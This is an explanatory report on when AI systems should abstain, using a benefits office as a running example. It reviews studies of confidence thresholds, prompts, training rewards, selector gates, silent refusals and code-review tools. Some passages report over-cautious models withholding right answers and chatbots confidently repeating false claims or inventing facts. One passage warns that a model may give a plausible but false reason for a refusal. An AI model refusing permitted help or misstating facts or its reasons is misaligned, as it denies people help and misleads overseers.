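Confidence targets work only if a model can compare its confidence with a number in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models that are now old. The researchers gave each of 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA four possible answers and ran the experiment in four phases.

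In the first phase the models had to choose an answer. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, recalibrated on 1,000 other questions.

In the second phase, GPT-4o was also given a fifth option, to abstain. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, but this lowered its error rate only slightly, from 36% when it had to answer everything to 31% on the questions it chose to answer.

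In the third phase, the researchers changed the model's confidence directly to test whether confidence causes abstention, which a correlation can't show. They averaged the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B over 25 questions it had answered confidently, then subtracted the average over 25 it had answered with little confidence. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without any change, 7% with the largest addition, and 67% with the largest subtraction.

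The experiment is good evidence of a causal link, but it has one weakness. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstention option. The difference between the sets may therefore partly reflect abstaining itself as well as confidence. In a statistical breakdown, shifts in confidence between the answers and the abstention option accounted for about 67% of the effect.

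In the fourth phase, the models were prompted to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but most did not apply it accurately. A model that is 80% confident and follows the instruction exactly should be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold is 80%. The last column shows the threshold at which each model, when 80% confident, was equally likely to do either.

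| Model | Abstained when free to choose | Confidence at which it abstained half the time | Stated threshold at which it was indifferent when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 75.7% |

Gemma was far too cautious. When instructed to answer only above 60% confidence, it withheld about half of the answers in which it was 80% confident. DeepSeek came closest to the ideal, but its behaviour changed so gradually with the threshold that it often answered when its confidence was well below the threshold and abstained when its confidence was well above it.

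The published coefficients suggest that the figures in the last column leave out the effect of a question's difficulty, and so describe only the hardest questions. At average difficulty, Gemma's indifference point would be about 62% and DeepSeek's about 96%.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. With the prompt used for the other three models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. That choice may explain some of Gemma's excess caution. An office that reworded its prompt could get a very different abstention rate at the same threshold.

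Raising the stated threshold also did little for reliability. A ten-point increase improved the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about one point. This may be because abstention tracked the models' stated confidence as well as their probabilities. The researchers had separately asked each model to state its confidence in words, and that stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they accounted for the probabilities. But it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities, which an external gate can use alone.

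### A default that a familiar name switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism that may explain some of the answers that models confidently make up. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, responds to questions about people by looking for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. One group of features, labelled "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress this default and let the model answer.

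When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. The researchers then activated the features for a known answer while asking about Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess.

The same misfire can happen without any interference when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Recognising his name had switched off its default of declining to answer. A benefits assistant with the same fault might decline to answer about an obscure local grant but invent the income limit for a well-known national programme.

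This evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, it suggests that some models already withhold answers by default in some form, and that familiarity is a poor test of when they should answer instead.

### Asking for abstention in the prompt

An office that rents its model usually can't see or change its internal activity, but it can change the prompt. The simplest approach is to tell the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, compared this with a longer prompt of their own, which has three parts:

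- a request to state a confidence with the answer
- a list of points: plus 1 for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one, and plus 0.4 for "I don't know"
- five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence

Researchers tested models on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess, which showed how many right answers it had withheld.

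| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| | "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44% | 99.9% |
| | "I don't know" | 70% | 33% | 84% |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68% | 99.7% |
| | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12% | 0.6% |
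| | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 81% |

The simple instruction affected the three models quite differently. Gemini withheld about a third of its answers, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its correct answers, and Llama withheld almost everything. The longer prompt gave more consistent results. Removing its request for a stated confidence cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25%, so that request seems to prevent excessive abstention.

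Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt, I-CALM, with an outside threshold on stated confidence, set to release the same share of answers. The threshold had a lower selective risk than the prompt for GPT-5 mini (32% compared with 36%), about the same for Gemini, and a higher one for Llama (57% compared with 52%). The paper reports that I-CALM targeted wrong answers 28.7% better on average than the threshold. The difference was −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the oldest model.

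The models did not follow the best strategy for the announced points. With those points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%, yet more than a third of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. In a further test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, at which GPT-5 mini should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure. Its selective risk (the share of its released answers that were wrong) stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points cut the risk to about 29%. But a right answer still earned only one point, so the model should have abstained every time, and it still gave about two-thirds of its right answers.

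This is a problem for confidence targets, which also rely on an announced penalty. An office that wants GPT-5 mini to be more careful would do better to praise abstention than to threaten large penalties, and it would have to test on its own cases to find the right amount of praise.

### Why ordinary training discourages declining

Prompts have to overcome whatever the model learned in training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several replies to a question, a program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes the better replies more likely. A common method compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same question. Suppose the benefits model writes four replies to a question, of which one is right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know". The table compares ordinary grading with a three-way reward based on a threshold of 0.8.

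| Reply | Ordinary reward | Compared with the others | Three-way reward | Compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.00 | 0.2 | +0.73 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.33 | −0.8 | −0.60 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.33 | −0.8 | −0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.47 |

Ordinary grading makes "I don't know" and wrong answers less likely by the same amount, while the three-way reward makes "I don't know" more likely. Ravikumar argues that ordinary rewards therefore discourage models from declining to answer, and that the habit of answering anyway spreads to tasks outside the training set.

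Yin and colleagues trained models on school mathematics without tools, and the models became more likely to invoke tools that were not available. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, averaged over two pairs of models. But the training reward can't fully explain the false tool use, because Yin and colleagues also saw more of it when they only switched reasoning on through the prompt.

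In early experiments that tested the reward more directly, Terven and colleagues trained two versions of each of three models, one with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and one with three-way rewards. They then scored both versions with penalties for wrong answers. The three-way version scored higher for every model on both sets of questions. For Qwen3-14B, the gain was 0.17 points per question on the trivia set TriviaQA and 0.31 on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. These gains are large, since a right answer earned at most 0.4 points.

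### Training the model or training a gate

In their main experiment, published in October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared three-way training of Qwen3-14B with gates outside the model. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns zero. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t, as with the benefits office's points.

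They trained four versions of the model by reinforcement learning, three times each. For the main gate they left the answering model alone and trained a *selector*, the separate scorer that earlier sections described. It learned from 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions, each marked right or wrong. These are average results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning:

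| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, worst version | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
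| Gate with the model's own score | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Gate with the selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector beat the model's own score in all three training runs. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the model's score. The extra graded answers alone can't explain this, because recalibrating the model's score on the same 8,000 answers changed almost nothing. The selector did better because it learned to assess each question and answer directly.

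Terven and colleagues conclude that their changes to the reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain. In three planned comparisons, they tested larger groups of replies, training on each question at several thresholds, and matching the penalty to the stated threshold. These changes raised the average score on TriviaQA by 0.008, 0.010 and 0.036 points, but the margins of error all included zero. The third change helped in two training runs and hurt in the other.

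These comparisons were between training methods, so they don't show that training had no effect. Reinforcement learning did teach Qwen3-14B to abstain, and all four trained versions scored far better than the untrained model with the threshold in its prompt. On TriviaQA, though, even the best version scored below the simple gate that used the model's own recalibrated score. On NQ-Open, the best version scored slightly above that gate, but both did worse than always abstaining.

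The trained models' behavior also changed little with the threshold. When Terven and colleagues raised the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by only about two percentage points in the two versions for which they report coverage. The same change halved the selector's coverage.

A penalty for wrong answers has no effect on training unless the model sometimes replies "I don't know". Suppose each reply's reward is compared with the average of the others in its group, and a group of four replies has one right answer and three wrong ones. With ordinary rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answer comes out 1.00 above the others' average and each wrong one 0.33 below. A three-way scheme that gives 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one produces the same results, because it lowers every reward in the group by 0.8 and the subtraction cancels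 the change. A developer could begin by training the model on examples of abstention, so that some appear in the groups.

However, the reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000. The twelve reinforcement learning runs still took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs on the same machine. With more training, reinforcement learning might match the selector, but the selector is the better choice for an office with a small budget.

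### A different set of questions

On NQ-Open, every method in the table scored below a system that always abstains. The selector came closest, but at a threshold of 0.65, for example, only 54% of the answers it released were right. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it on TriviaQA and did not refit it for NQ-Open. It still ranked the new answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, so the larger problem was probably its calibration.

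The result looked worse than it was because the grading program accepted only exact matches to a listed answer. A person reviewed 150 responses with AI help and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting these cases left the TriviaQA result almost unchanged and raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, which is too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining. Most responses were not reviewed, so the true score could be higher.

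### Where training has helped

Other training efforts have had more success. Terven and colleagues point to TruthRL, which also uses three rewards but has different data and settings and uses a language model to judge whether answers are right. Tsvilodub and colleagues also got models to abstain more often when they should, using a reward that discouraged reasoning after a model had detected missing information. Among commercial models, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini in OpenAI's published SimpleQA comparison. OpenAI's later training probably accounts for much of that difference, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

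The studies that helped most with missing information addressed a different problem from a confidence threshold. A model can learn to recognise that a file contains no proof of address, because the gap is visible in the text. It is harder for the model to judge whether its answer has a 70% or an 80% chance of being right, and the benefits office may want to change the threshold later. The office could therefore let the model ask for missing documents and keep a confidence threshold for the answers it does give.

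If the office changes the prompt or model so that the model itself can abstain, it should run the 1,000 test cases again. The model will decline some cases before the confidence threshold is applied, and the remaining answers could be more or less reliable than before at the same score. An answer that scores 0.8 might then be right 70% of the time, and the office would have to recalibrate the score before it could keep its threshold.

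## False positives against silent refusals

The benefits office has to decide how many answers to withhold and how visible a withheld answer should be. These decisions affect each other because offices adjust their systems in response to complaints, and people seldom complain about silent refusals, which look like a negative answer or like nothing to report.

### How withholding goes unseen

A silent refusal can take at least five forms. Here is how each would look in the benefits office:

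| Kind | What happened | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|---|
| "No" for "could not tell" | Nothing in the file shows where she lives | "You are not eligible" |
| Omitted finding | The assistant confirmed two benefits and withheld a third | A list of two benefits |
| Check that never ran | The population register was offline | "No problems found" |
| Empty result | The search for her past payments timed out | A blank list of payments |
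| Substitute model | The usual model was down, so a weaker one answered | An ordinary-looking answer |

The mother can't tell, for example, a blank list caused by a timeout from a blank list that means the office never paid her.

An AI assistant's unfounded "no" can be convincing. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated chatbots' answers about the news. The Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Google's Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini replied that none had been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A companion toolkit lists a related error, in which an assistant wrongly states whether a source is available.

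A switch to a weaker substitute model is the hardest to notice because the applicant still gets an answer. Suppose the substitute drafts "not eligible" with a score of 0.85. The office calibrated its scores on the usual model, so only 65% of the substitute's answers with that score might be right. The gate would still release the draft. The office needs to calibrate the substitute separately, or withhold answers until the usual model is back and tell people why.

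### Why complaints push the threshold up

Suppose one in four people who get a wrong answer from the assistant complain. Of those whose right answer it silently withholds, only one in a hundred does, perhaps because a neighbour in the same position got the benefit. Both rates are invented. Applied to the 1,000 test cases, they give:

| Threshold | Wrong, released | Right, withheld | Complaints | Points when L = 4 |
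|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 0 | 78 | −550 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 60 | 43 | −50 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 180 | 24 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 330 | 13 | **200** |
| 0.9 | 10 | 500 | 8 | 150 |
| Never answer | 0 | 690 | **7** | 0 |

If a manager judged the assistant by the number of complaints about it, each increase in the confidence threshold would look like an improvement because complaints would fall. The manager would raise the threshold at every review and eventually switch the assistant off.

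By minimising complaints, the manager unintentionally sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Here a wrong answer is 25 times as likely to cause a complaint as a correct answer that is withheld, so the manager is acting as if L were 25. The usual formula, L / (1 + L), then gives a confidence threshold of 0.96, although the office thinks L is 4.

If the page tells people that the assistant has withheld an answer, more of them will write in. If one in 16 of those whose withheld answer was right did so, the ratio would be 4 and a threshold of 0.8 would produce the fewest complaints. The office can't count on getting that ratio, so even with visible refusals it shouldn't set the threshold by complaints alone. It also needs to check a sample of the answers it withholds.

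### Code reviewers that comment only when confident

Software companies have for years used *static analysis* programs, which look for bugs in code without running it. Each warning they show is a conclusion given to a developer rather than withheld. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes the company's practice up to January 2018. Google allowed a check to appear during code review only if fewer than 10% of its warnings were "effective false positives", which it defined as warnings that developers didn't act on. Even a correct warning counted as an effective false positive if the developer misunderstood and ignored it.

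Developers could respond to a warning by clicking "Please fix" or "Not useful". If the number of "Not useful" clicks rose above 10% of the number of "Please fix" clicks, Google disabled the program that produced the warning until its authors improved it. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, and the tools received about 250 "Not useful" clicks. Both buttons appeared only on warnings, so nobody could use them to report a bug that the tools had missed.

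The clicks didn't measure errors reliably either. One check warned developers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week somebody reported the warning as wrong, but it was always right. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the developer had used another. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the reports stopped. Making the check less sensitive instead would have suppressed correct warnings because the message was badly worded.

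Google had good reason to be strict. An earlier tool, FindBugs, had shown so many unhelpful warnings that developers lost confidence in it, which was one of two reasons Google dropped it from code review in 2011. If developers don't read a warning, it helps them no more than if the tool had withheld it.

Current AI reviewers have moved the same way. GitHub writes in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that it aimed for thoroughness when it started building its reviewer in 2024, but later concluded that "silence is better than noise". The reviewer now makes no comment in 29% of reviews. GitHub adjusts it using developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, whether they fix the flagged problems, and internal tests on code with known faults. Only the tests can reveal a bug that the reviewer failed to mention. GitHub reports several gains in positive feedback but no figure for missed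 bugs.

A developer who gets no comment can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing or found something but wasn't sure enough to mention it. The difference matters much more to a team that treats silence as approval than to one whose engineers read every change themselves.

How readily a tool should comment depends on the team. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compared 15 AI reviewers and found that those that commented more caught more problems, but also made less confident suggestions that developers ignored. The ranking depended heavily on how the benchmark weighed missed problems against ignored comments. Ten different tools reached the top five under at least one weighting, with nothing else changed.

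### When a withheld change goes to a person

Meta's system withholds openly. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe how it approves some code changes with no human reviewer. For changes written by AI tools, it works roughly like this:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and tools without a good record.
2. A model scores how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly an outage, and only the lowest-risk changes go on.
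3. A language model reads the change. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find that every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. One sign of risk is enough to stop approval.

A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer, so a false refusal takes up an engineer's time and somebody notices it. Meta had many false refusals at a time when changes per developer had risen 51% in a year and reviewers were getting to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours. The company relaxed the second step to admit the safest 50% of changes instead of the safest 25%.

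After this, the system approved 60% of eligible changes. It has reviewed 535,290 changes in total. Engineers later reversed these at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. These figures are weak evidence for Adams and colleagues' view that the looser threshold did no harm. The paper gives no approval or error rates for the stricter threshold, and its totals mix changes from before and after the threshold was loosened. The system also picks the safest changes, so they should cause fewer incidents even if its review contributes nothing. The paper's claim that the system cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be literally true, because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

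Google and GitHub became more selective when users could see the bad warnings but not the missing ones. Meta became less selective when its own engineers saw many refusals. Three companies can't prove a rule, and each had other reasons, but this pattern fits the complaint calculation.

### Chatbots that stopped declining

A chatbot that replies "I can't answer that" also refuses in full view, and over the past two years chatbots have largely stopped doing so. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts each reply into one of three groups: it refutes the claim, repeats it, or gives a non-response such as not having enough context to judge. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots' results a year apart. In a press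 release on the same audit, NewsGuard (2025) adds the share of replies that either repeated the claim or declined, which fell from 49% to 35%. The other figures follow from these:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Coverage | 69% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 26% | 35% |

False answers nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but correct answers also rose by 14 points. Which year was better depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the benefits office's scoring rule, the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18L per 100 questions and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35L. The 2024 chatbots do better if L is above 0.82, so anyone who thinks repeating a false claim is at least as bad as refuting one is good should prefer the 2024 chatbots, which sometimes declined to answer. At L = 4, the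 chatbots from both years score below one that never answers.

NewsGuard blames real-time web search, which let chatbots answer questions they would once have declined but also exposed them to unreliable websites. The audit can't isolate the effect of search, because the models and the false claims also changed.

The BBC's results went the other way when its journalists rated the same four assistants in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025. Refusals fell from 13 to one, and the share of responses with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini accounted for 12 of the refusals in the first round and none in the second, while its share of responses with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. So a chatbot can refuse less and still make fewer mistakes if its underlying model improves enough. This comparison is also imperfect, because the BBC used paid versions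 of some products in the first round and free versions in the second, and the second round had only 237 responses.

Newer audits suggest that chatbots' answers have improved since 2025. According to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January 2026. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. This weakens the case for declining, because somebody whose chatbot won't answer may well turn to a search engine and do worse.

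### How people react to an AI that abstains

Withholding bad answers could lead users to ignore a system's good answers too. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 600 people and analysed data from the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding.

Each person made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They picked an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice. For 242 of them, the adviser displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had told this group in the instructions that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial. The other 213 got advice every time. On the last two decisions everyone got advice, and the researchers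 counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15 percentage points among people who considered themselves experts. Acceptance fell by five points among the others, a drop that could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant (p = 0.016). People's actual skill, measured by how often their first choices were good, did not predict how they responded to abstention.

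The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice, and the AI's advice was always sound. The results therefore show how people react when advice is sometimes missing, but they don't measure any gain from withholding the worst advice. A system that did this selectively would improve the advice that remains, which might raise acceptance further.

Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice. When their first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session among experts who always got advice, but rose from 61% to 67% among those whose AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues think that judging one recommendation after another is tiring, and that experts welcomed the break. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, 2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale. But the researchers estimate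 that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the 15-point difference needs another explanation.

In the benefits office, caseworkers probably resemble the experts, and many applicants probably resemble the other group. A caseworker's tool could then give no advice on some cases without losing her trust. When the assistant abstains, an applicant who depends on it may need more help than the words "No advice available." The experiment didn't test messages that gave a reason or suggested a next step.

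### Wrong advice and people's own "I don't know"

An assistant that always answers can also change whether its users admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, an AI model the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

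The first experiment used the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The later ones showed its recorded wrong answers instead. In the last experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it. In three of the experiments, half the people earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
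|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812), no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843), no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853), no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to wrong advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" in every condition. It also replaced right answers with wrong ones, so people must have abandoned some answers they knew or could have worked out. In the second experiment, where no money was at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

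Putting money at stake helped a little. People asked for advice less often, and in the last two experiments those with AI declined somewhat more often, but still far too rarely for their own good. In the final experiment, the payment rule implies an average loss of about 39 cents per person with the AI's advice and about 4 cents without it.

The film questions are an extreme case, because the advice was almost always wrong. When the researchers tried a few of the questions on current models, the models got most of those right. Nobody has yet shown that the effect is as strong when advice is usually correct, or that an AI that openly declines to answer would lead its users to decline more often.

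Even so, the experiments weaken the common argument that doubtful answers can be released because users can judge for themselves. An applicant who reads a confident "eligible" is less likely to notice that she wasn't sure. A false positive can therefore also do harm by removing doubts she would otherwise have acted on, for example by phoning the office, and the office should count this harm when it sets L.

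### Making a refusal visible

The simplest fix is to state that something is missing. A page that lists two confirmed benefits could begin with "We checked six benefits. Two are confirmed, three are ruled out, and one is undecided." The applicant then knows about the sixth benefit even though the assistant has given no conclusion about it. "No problems found" could become "We ran four of five checks and found no problems. The address check is not working." A blank payment list needs a message stating whether the search finished.

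The page can also give the reason, as Jülich proposes for every "undetermined". The office could use four *reason codes*, or short labels, each with its own message:

| Reason code | What the applicant reads | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | "We have no proof of your address. Please send a lease or a letter from your landlord." | Applicant |
| Conflicting evidence | "Your file has leases in two towns. Which one is current?" | Applicant |
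| Check failed | "Our address check is down. You don't need to do anything." | Engineers |
| Out of time | "We haven't finished checking. A caseworker will take over by Thursday." | Office |

If the register is down but the message gives the code for missing evidence, the mother can waste a week looking for documents that the office may not need. The office should therefore use "check failed" only for checks that could not run.

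*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) similarly bases an AI agent's next step on what is missing. If the request is ambiguous, the agent should ask. If a source is out of date or conflicts with another, it should retrieve a better one or resolve the conflict. If it lacks permission, it should seek approval or abstain. More reasoning helps only if the agent's answer is still weak after these problems are resolved. The paper proposes this scheme without testing it, but the scheme explains why a bare "I'm not sure" is a poor message, since it doesn't tell the user which of these steps to take.

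A few answers will have enough evidence, pass every check and still score below the threshold. The office could add a fifth code for these and send them to a caseworker, since the applicant has no missing information to supply.

The gate should record the reason code when it blocks an answer. If the language model explains the refusal afterwards, it may produce a plausible reason that isn't the real one. Reconstructing the figures later from the wording of replies is also risky. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check their count of "I don't know" replies, but found both models unreliable at the task.

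### Giving the part that is established

The assistant can often release part of an answer. The mother's payslips show that her income is under the limit, so the assistant could tell her, "We can't decide yet, because we have no proof of your address. Your income is under the limit." The missing proof comes first because someone who reads the good news first may stop there and assume she has the benefit. Each part the assistant releases is a conclusion, so it needs a score above the threshold like any other.

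Partial action is possible too. Armesto and Kolb describe a travel agent program that may hold a seat at a quoted fare but needs approval to buy the ticket. If approval never comes, it releases the hold. Similarly, the benefits office could record today as the mother's application date. If her lease arrives in two weeks, her payments would run from today and she would lose only time.

An office that refuses well can also set a higher threshold for releasing answers. When an applicant lost half a point from a withheld answer, the earlier formula gave a threshold of 0.7. If a saved date and a clear request cut that loss to a tenth of a point, the ratio becomes (0.1 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.22 and the threshold rises to 0.78.

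### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, says they should express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. The 2025 versions rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The Model Spec also says a model should either help as well as it can or make clear how it is not helping, and should never pass off deliberately poor work as its best.

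Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be neither more nor less confident than the evidence supports, and should acknowledge when it doesn't know. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so rather than present a watered-down result as complete, though it doesn't always have to explain why. Even when a business has restricted what Claude may discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

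Both documents therefore rule out most silent refusals, but they govern the model and not the software around it. Claude could write "I can't tell from this file", and the office's web page could still show a blank space. Whoever builds the rest of the system has to set the rule about substitute models or checks that never ran. The OpenAI ranking also doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the next, so it can't supply a value for L.

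### When silence is right

People tend to disregard notices that appear constantly. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which clinicians who received many automated recommendations accepted far fewer of them, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. In another study they cite, radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using an AI's suggestions because weighing them was too tiring. Google's compiler team found that developers ignored warnings, so it turned the important ones into errors that stop the program from building.

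At a threshold of 0.8, the benefits assistant withholds 600 answers in every 1,000 cases. This is less of a burden for applicants than it sounds, because each sees only the notice about her own case, in response to a question she asked. A caseworker who handles 40 files a day would see about 24 notices a day, and by the end of the week she might dismiss them unread. A single list sorted by reason code would serve her better, with the broken register as one entry at the top instead of a line in every file.

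An automated code reviewer has even less reason to report every suggestion it is unsure about. Suppose one in 20 of the suggestions it suppresses is correct. A developer who spent a minute on each would need about 20 minutes to find one real problem, and many of those problems would be trivial. Listing every suppressed suggestion would also defeat the purpose of the threshold. The tool can instead include one line stating which files it examined and that it reports only problems above a set confidence. That line takes a second to read and removes most of the ambiguity about what the tool's silence means.

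Silence does the least harm when nobody asked a question and nobody relies on the absence of an answer. An autocomplete tool that offers no suggestion misleads no one, because the writer doesn't take the gap to mean that her sentence is correct. Silence does the most harm when the reader will treat it as a result, as with a medical scan, a security check or a list of benefits. The office can ask whether the applicant would do anything differently if she knew that the assistant had withheld something. The mother would send her lease, so she needs to know. An applicant who has already proved that he earns too much to qualify doesn't need to hear that the assistant couldn't confirm his address.

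Withholding some of the detail can also be justified. If the office suspects that a lease is forged, explaining exactly which feature raised suspicion would help the forger do better next time. The office can tell the applicant that it hasn't accepted the document and that a caseworker will contact him, and keep the full reason in its own records. An honest tenant with an odd-looking lease still knows that his case is open and whom to ask about it.

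## Testing the policy and watching it in use

Caseworkers have settled the outcomes of all 1,000 of the benefits office's test cases, so every question in them has an answer. The office can use them to measure how often the assistant is wrong and how often it withholds a right answer, but not to check whether it declines when a file supports no answer, as with the mother of two. Once the assistant is in use, checking its answers is harder because the office no longer knows the right outcome of each case.

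### Test cases in pairs

The office can make most of the missing test cases from the ones it already has:

| Kind of case | How the office makes it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | A settled case with its complete file | "Eligible" or "not eligible" |
| Missing document | The same file without its only proof of address | Ask for proof of address |
| Conflicting documents | The same file plus a current lease in another town | Ask which lease is current |
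| False premise | A question about why the office cut a payment that it never cut | Reply that the office did not cut it |
| No answer yet | A question about next year's income limit, before parliament has voted | Reply that nobody knows yet |
| Broken checker | A case that needs the population register, run with the register switched off | Report that the address check is down |

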